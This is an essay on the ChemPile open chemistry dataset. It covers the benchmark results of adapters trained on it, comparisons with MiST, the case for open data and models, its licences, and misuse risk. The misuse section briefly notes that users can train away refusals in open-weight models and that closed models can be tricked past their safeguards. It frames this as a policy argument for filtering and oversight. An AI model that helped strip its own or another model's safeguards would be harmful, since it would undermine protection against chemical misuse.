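LIFT's reported total doesn't seem to match its topic scores. ChemBench's topics differ greatly in size, and a later paper, *MiST* (Bran, Xie and colleagues, 2025), gives scores precise enough to work out the sizes. On technical chemistry, for example, scores of 42.11%, 44.74% and 50.00% correspond to 16, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 38. The same arithmetic gives 92 inorganic questions, 429 organic, 675 on toxicity and safety, and 1,000 on chemical preference. With topics weighted by number of questions, every other row agrees with its reported total to within rounding, but LIFT comes out at about 0.39. Unless some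 of its topic scores are wrong, training on the tables alone made the model worse overall.

This matters because the two table-based subsets make up more than half of the ChemPile. But these results aren't enough to dismiss the tables. The LIFT adapter was trained on only about 0.3% of its subset, while the Education adapter was trained on about three quarters of its subset. ChemBench also has few questions about the kind of data in the tables, such as how well a given molecule dissolves. None of the runs used more than about 0.5% of the whole corpus, and the Code subset had no adapter of its own.

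More than a third of the merged model's improvement came on questions about chemists' preferences rather than chemical facts. These questions ask which of two molecules a medicinal chemist would rather pursue. The original model scored 0.50 on them, which is chance level, and the merged model scored 0.55. That increase accounts for about 50 of the merged model's roughly 130 additional correct answers.

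The conversations in the Instruction subset didn't help either. Adding them to the mix of adapters gave a total score of 0.46, slightly below the ensemble's 0.47. However, the paper lists the same scores for both on all nine topics, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

### What longer chemistry training adds

MiST is a useful comparison because Bran and colleagues trained a model on much more chemistry text and measured what each training stage contributed. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, which has fewer than half as many weights as the model in the ChemPile experiments. They continued its pretraining on 2.9 billion tokens, in three passes, then fine-tuned it on about 1 billion tokens of questions, answers and worked reasoning.

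The instruction-tuned version of the original model scored 35.1% on ChemBench. Fine-tuning without the extra pretraining gave 41.0%, and doing both gave 45.4%, so the extra pretraining added 4.4 points. The ChemPile adapters added a similar amount, but they started from a stronger model and used far less text. The final model scored within two points of the ChemPile models, although it is smaller.

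Bran and colleagues also had a better version of IsSmile. They took 10,000 molecules from PubChem, a public database, and damaged copies of their SMILES by randomly deleting grammar characters. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of the intact and damaged strings:

score = (average for intact strings − average for damaged strings) / pooled standard deviation

A model that can't tell the two apart, such as one that always answers "Yes", scores 0. The 3-billion-weight model's score rose from 0.96 to 1.56 with the extra pretraining, and to 1.65 after fine-tuning. Bran and colleagues argue that a model needs a score above 1.5 before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers, can teach it to reason about chemistry.

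The best evidence comes from an experiment that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict reaction products. Reinforcement learning on the original model left its accuracy at 0%, because it never produced a correct answer to reward. When the extra pretraining and fine-tuning came first, the model reached 25.2% before reinforcement learning and 29.8% after it, when reasoning before answering, so most of the improvement came from the earlier stages.

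Bran and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with fewer than 2 billion weights often failed to gain new abilities even after extensive training on specialist text. Pythia-1B was well below that size, so training it on 250 billion tokens of papers may have been the wrong way to improve it, which would help explain the 2023 results. MiST also included some general web text to preserve the model's ordinary language, much as ChemNLP had done with Wikipedia.

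### The model that never came

OpenBioML had planned to release models as well as datasets, but ChemNLP seems never to have released a flagship model. Mirza and colleagues' ChemPile collection on Hugging Face contains no models, and their adapters were a test of the data rather than a finished product.

A 2026 snapshot of the ChemPile collection shows about 8,300 recent downloads for mLIFT and between 65 and 609 for each of the other subsets. These counts include automated downloads and don't show whether anyone trained a model on the data. No later model trained on the ChemPile seems to have become well known. Bran and colleagues list MiST's main pretraining sources as ChemRxiv, a collection of open papers called S2ORC, web pages filtered for chemistry, and PubChem. The ChemPile isn't among them, although Schwaller is an author of both the MiST and ChemPile papers.

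## Jablonka's case for open chemistry models and the objections

Jablonka has made much of his written case for openness in papers with co-authors. He began with data, before he worked on language models. In 2022, the year before ChemNLP started, he published an article in Nature Chemistry with Luc Patiny and Berend Smit, his doctoral supervisor. Smit's group introduced it in EPFL's *Perspective in Nature Chemistry* as Jablonka and Patiny's "vision on Open Science and Chemical Data".

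In 2024 Jablonka was one of five speakers in a session called "Foundation Models - Open for science and open to the world" at re:publica, a German conference on digital society. According to the abstract in re:publica's *Kevin Jablonka*, the speakers planned to present four pilot projects from the Helmholtz Association, a group of German research centres, and to discuss what foundation models can and can't do. The abstract doesn't define openness and is shared by all five speakers, so it is weak evidence of Jablonka's own views.

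A call for openness can mean that chemists should publish their raw data, that companies should release their model weights, or that everyone should use licences that allow any kind of reuse. An argument for one of these doesn't automatically support the others.

### Publishing the data

Jablonka, Patiny and Smit began their 2022 article by noting that nearly all laboratory instruments record data digitally, but most of the data is never published or ends up in a form that software can't use. They wanted chemical data to be both open and structured. They again used pancake recipes as an example, this time to show the value of structure. A search engine can show recipes from several websites side by side because the sites label ingredients and cooking times in a standard way. If chemists labelled their spectra like this, anyone could find every published spectrum of a compound with a web search.

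The article concedes the obvious objection that chemists have little reason to do the extra work. If a reaction works after 99 failed attempts, hardly anyone will spend 99% of their reporting time on the failures, even though a model that recommends reaction conditions needs to learn from them. The article proposes that electronic lab notebooks convert each file to an open format as soon as it leaves the instrument, so that sharing takes the chemist almost no effort. This should work well for spectra, but it helps less with the order in which reagents were added, which a person still has to write down.

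By 2025 Jablonka was putting more emphasis on models that can handle untidy data. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025), a long review that Jablonka initiated and led, argues that structured data can't capture the full complexity of chemistry. Results can depend on things chemists rarely record, such as seasonal changes in the laboratory, and on skills they can't easily put into words. Chemical data also comes in many small tables, each with its own variables. These are hard to combine in a conventional model, but a language model might learn from all of them together.

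The ChemPile's tables range from 1,935 tokens, for a table on hydrogen storage materials, to 5.8 billion, for a collection of crystal structures. Alampara and colleagues argue that the small tables provide much of the diversity. That seems right, but a model trained on a single pass through the ChemPile will learn very little from a table of 1,935 tokens unless someone repeats it. The three largest tables total about 16 billion tokens. One of them holds 5 billion tokens of molecular features that any user could regenerate with RDKit, a free program.

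The ChemPile also does little about the lack of data on failed experiments. Its tables come mostly from existing databases, so they leave out experiments that nobody reported.

### Reproducibility

The GPT-3 study shows what can go wrong with closed models. OpenAI withdrew about a dozen older models in January 2024, including the original GPT-3 family, roughly a month before the study appeared in its journal. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiments on the models Jablonka and his co-authors used.

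Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe three separate problems with closed models:

- **Versioning.** A company can change or retire a model at any time. OpenAI updated both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, and on one test of recognising prime numbers their scores changed by as much as 60%.
- **Credit assignment.** A commercial product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and web search. A researcher who sees a good answer can't tell which part produced it.
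- **Information restriction.** The product returns text, but usually not the probabilities that the model gave to other possible answers.

The last two hardly affected GPT-3, which OpenAI offered as a plain language model with access to its probabilities. They would affect anyone who tried to run ChemNLP's tests on a current commercial product. IsSmile, for instance, compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the GPT-3 era that lets users look up the probability of a token they choose.

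One objection is that only closed models may be good enough. Michaelov and colleagues reply that researchers shouldn't choose a closed model on reported performance alone, because they can't reliably compare it with an open one. This argument is convincing for research about language models, such as a study of whether chemistry training helps. It matters much less to a chemist who asks a model for a synthesis route and then tests it in the lab. Michaelov and colleagues themselves accept using a closed model to produce a one-off solution that somebody can verify, such as a mathematical proof.

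The GPT-3 study contains both kinds of claim. Its general conclusion, that fine-tuned language models can work well with small chemical datasets, has held up fairly well, since Van Herck and colleagues later found much the same with open-weight models. But nobody can check the exact GPT-3 scores any more.

Even with open weights, a researcher can't rule out that a model has already seen the test questions if its training data is secret. Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, which ChemNLP used in 2023, among the most open models. For the 2025 experiments, Jablonka's group switched to Qwen2.5, whose training data isn't public. The switch was sensible if the aim was a good score, but it gave up some of the project's original openness. The comparison with the original Qwen model reduces the risk of misleading results, because any questions that Qwen had already seen would have helped both versions.

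The group also used closed models to write part of the ChemPile. The versioning problem is milder here because the conversations that GPT-4o-mini wrote are available for download and will stay the same whatever OpenAI does with the model, although nobody could regenerate them exactly once it is gone.

### Access and cost

Alampara and colleagues worry that AI could concentrate power in the few large companies that control the best models, and that researchers at smaller institutions will lose out. They discuss this only briefly and give no figures. Yang, Chen and Evans (2026) provide better evidence in *Large language models in materials science and the need for open-source approaches*. They tested open-weight models on two tasks where earlier researchers had used OpenAI's models.

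Both tasks involved metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic molecules. In the first task, the models read a paper and extracted six conditions used to make a material. Yang and colleagues tested models with between 14 billion and 355 billion weights. Most were right more than 90% of the time, and the largest reached 100%. A model with 32 billion weights scored 94.7% and can run on a high-end Mac desktop, so a research group could process thousands of papers without paying for each one or sending unpublished work to a company.

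The second task was to recommend conditions for making a material from given ingredients. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models on 4,990 examples, and all three matched the median score that an earlier study had reported for GPT-4o. But they found serious problems with the test. Some answers were far more common than others, so a model could do well by memorizing the usual ones. Part of the score was for repeating the ingredients from the question, which nearly every answer got right. Because the original test set wasn't available, the open models answered different questions from GPT-4o. The result shows that open models can be fine-tuned for the task at reasonable cost, but it is poor evidence that any of these models understands how to make the materials.

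Even "reasonable cost" depends on the lab. The largest of the three models needed four data-centre processors, or two with a compressed version that was slightly less accurate. Many universities can afford that. Open weights make it much cheaper to adapt a model, but pretraining one from scratch is still expensive.

Yang and colleagues point out that "open-source" usually means that a model's weights are available, even if its training data isn't, and they think this is enough for most research applications. If they are right, a typical chemistry group can fine-tune a good open-weight model on its own results without using the ChemPile. The best arguments for open training data are then the narrower ones, that researchers can use it to check what a model has seen and to study how the data affects the model.

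### General models and specialised ones

ChemNLP's founders assumed that chemistry would benefit from a model trained on chemistry. Alampara, Jablonka and colleagues are fairly cautious about this in their review. They discuss optimisation, in which a model proposes molecules or reaction conditions, learns how well they did and tries to improve on them. In one study they cite, a model trained on chemistry did better than general ones, but in another, GPT-4 beat two specialised models at proposing changes to molecules.

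Their hypothesised explanation is that size matters more than specialisation. They expect a chemistry model to consistently beat a general model of the same size with a similar amount of training, but they expect a much larger model to usually win even if it is the general one. This fits the evidence from ChemBench and MiST reasonably well. Extra chemistry training improved small models, while the models that beat human chemists on many questions were large general ones.

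If the hypothesis is right, it counts against the original plan. A volunteer project has the resources to train a model with a billion weights, or perhaps 7 billion, but chemists can already download general models that are dozens of times larger. According to Yang and colleagues, the Qwen and GLM series have moved towards matching or even surpassing closed models. A small open chemistry model therefore has to compete with large open general models as well as closed ones.

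A small specialised model could still be worth having where cost or privacy matters most. Training a large open model further on the ChemPile might also be worthwhile, as it would combine the two advantages. The 2025 experiments used a model with only 7 billion weights, so they don't show how much a larger one would gain. A larger model may already have learned most of what is in the textbooks and papers. The data tables seem more likely to contain something new to it, but they were the part of the ChemPile that did worst in those experiments.

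### What the licences allow

Mirza and colleagues say the ChemPile has a "permissive license", but an appendix to the same paper lists five licences, and most of them aren't very permissive.

| Licence | Subsets | Tokens | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | LIFT, mLIFT, Education, Caption | 44.5 billion | No commercial use; adaptations must have the same licence |
| AGPL 3.0 | Code | 18.0 billion | Commercial use allowed; derived software must come with its source code |
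| CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 | Paper | 14.1 billion | No commercial use; no sharing of adapted versions |
| CC BY 4.0 | Instruction | 396 million | Credit only |
| CC BY-SA | Reasoning | 20 million | Commercial use allowed; adaptations must have the same licence |

Five of the eight subsets, with about 76% of the tokens, exclude commercial use. Nearly all of the rest is computer code. A company that wanted chemistry text would be left with about 416 million tokens, or 0.5% of the dataset, and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of that. University researchers can use far more, but they would have to think carefully before releasing a model under a licence that allows commercial use, because it is legally unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data.

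The 2022 article was more liberal, suggesting licences such as CC BY or a donation to the public domain for data that others are supposed to reuse. But the ChemPile's compilers were collecting other people's work and couldn't give away rights they didn't own. Mirza and colleagues say that their licences preserve the terms of the original sources.

The Instruction subset is a partial exception. GPT-4o-mini produced it by rephrasing text from Education, Reasoning and Paper. The first two require adaptations to keep the same licence, and the third doesn't allow adaptations to be shared. Yet the result is available under CC BY, which permits almost any use. The rephrased papers may individually have had looser licences than the subset as a whole, but Mirza and colleagues don't give this or any other explanation. A cautious user should check where each conversation came from, which is possible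 because the records list the source dataset.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models, and a CC licence on the resulting text can't remove that restriction. But a small chemistry model probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, and the terms probably don't bind someone who has only downloaded the data. DeepSeek, by contrast, released DeepSeek-R1 under the permissive MIT licence and allows developers to train other models on its output.

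Some records make it hard to follow even the basic rule of giving credit. The cleaning software removed author names from the articles. ChemRxiv records list author names and the licence in separate fields, but bioRxiv and medRxiv records have only a file identifier and the text. For Code, the paper and the dataset's Hugging Face page give different licences, and a note at the top of the printed code sample gives a third, a version of the GPL.

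Most of this could be fixed. Volunteers recorded a licence for each table they added, and the scripts are public, so somebody could rebuild LIFT from only the tables that allow commercial use. Companies might want that version. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies helped pay for OpenFold, an open project to predict protein structures, because they didn't want to depend on Google. OpenFold publishes its models with the full training data and source code. It would be harder to attract this kind of support for a chemistry dataset that companies mostly can't use commercially.

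Anyone can download and inspect the ChemPile, and Alampara and colleagues, four of whom also worked on it, call it the only open-source chemistry dataset large enough for pretraining. But "open source" normally implies that anyone may use the material for any purpose, which isn't true for three quarters of the tokens.

### Misuse

The most serious objection to open chemistry models is that the same knowledge can help people do harm. The review has a chapter on this. Anagha Aneesh was the main author of the review's safety and ethics sections, but Jablonka edited the whole text, so he presumably agrees with their general position. He also discloses in the review that OpenAI has paid him as a contractor to look for weaknesses in its models.

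Alampara and colleagues argue that language models may not create new chemical risks but can amplify existing ones. They think practical obstacles still offer a good deal of protection, because a malicious user would also need equipment, controlled materials and hands-on skill, and a model's written answer provides only part of the skill. They still warn against complacency, because making the task even slightly easier could help such a user, and checks on the supply of materials sometimes fail.

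They don't discuss in that chapter whether openness changes the risk, although it clearly does. A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and correct a mistake after release. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can train away the model's refusals. The difference is smaller if closed models are easy to trick, and Alampara and colleagues believe that models will always be vulnerable to users who look for ways around their safeguards. Even so, a safeguard is useful if it stops most people.

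The usual defence of the ChemPile would be that its contents were already public, which is a fair point about any single document but a weaker one about a collection meant to make chemistry easier for a model to learn. The review's warning against complacency applies here too. Mirza and colleagues don't discuss misuse in the main text or datasheets of the ChemPile paper, and none of the filters they describe there screens for hazardous material. The dataset does include safety data sheets with standard hazard and precaution statements, which could help a model give better safety advice.

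Filtering would be a natural precaution for an open project, because users can train away a model's refusals but can't easily get it to reveal what it never learned. Alampara and colleagues discuss a related technique, unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They see two problems that also apply to filtering. Dangerous knowledge is hard to define in chemistry, because an ordinary product such as bleach can be harmless in one context and hazardous in another. Removing too much would also make the model less useful, and might take out information that keeps people safe in the lab.

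These are good reasons to filter narrowly, but they don't show that a narrow filter would be useless. Because the ChemPile is modular, it would be fairly easy to publish a filtered version and measure what a model trained on it loses. That wouldn't undo the release of the original files, which people have been downloading since 2025.

Alampara and colleagues want governments to focus regulation on a small class of "advanced chemical models", such as those trained on sensitive data that isn't widely available, and to leave low-risk research alone. They also propose an international oversight body, independent audits for high-stakes uses and a duty to publish safety test results. A model trained only on the ChemPile would probably avoid the strictest rules under their example, because its data is public. They don't address whether a developer could release the weights of a model in the regulated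 class.
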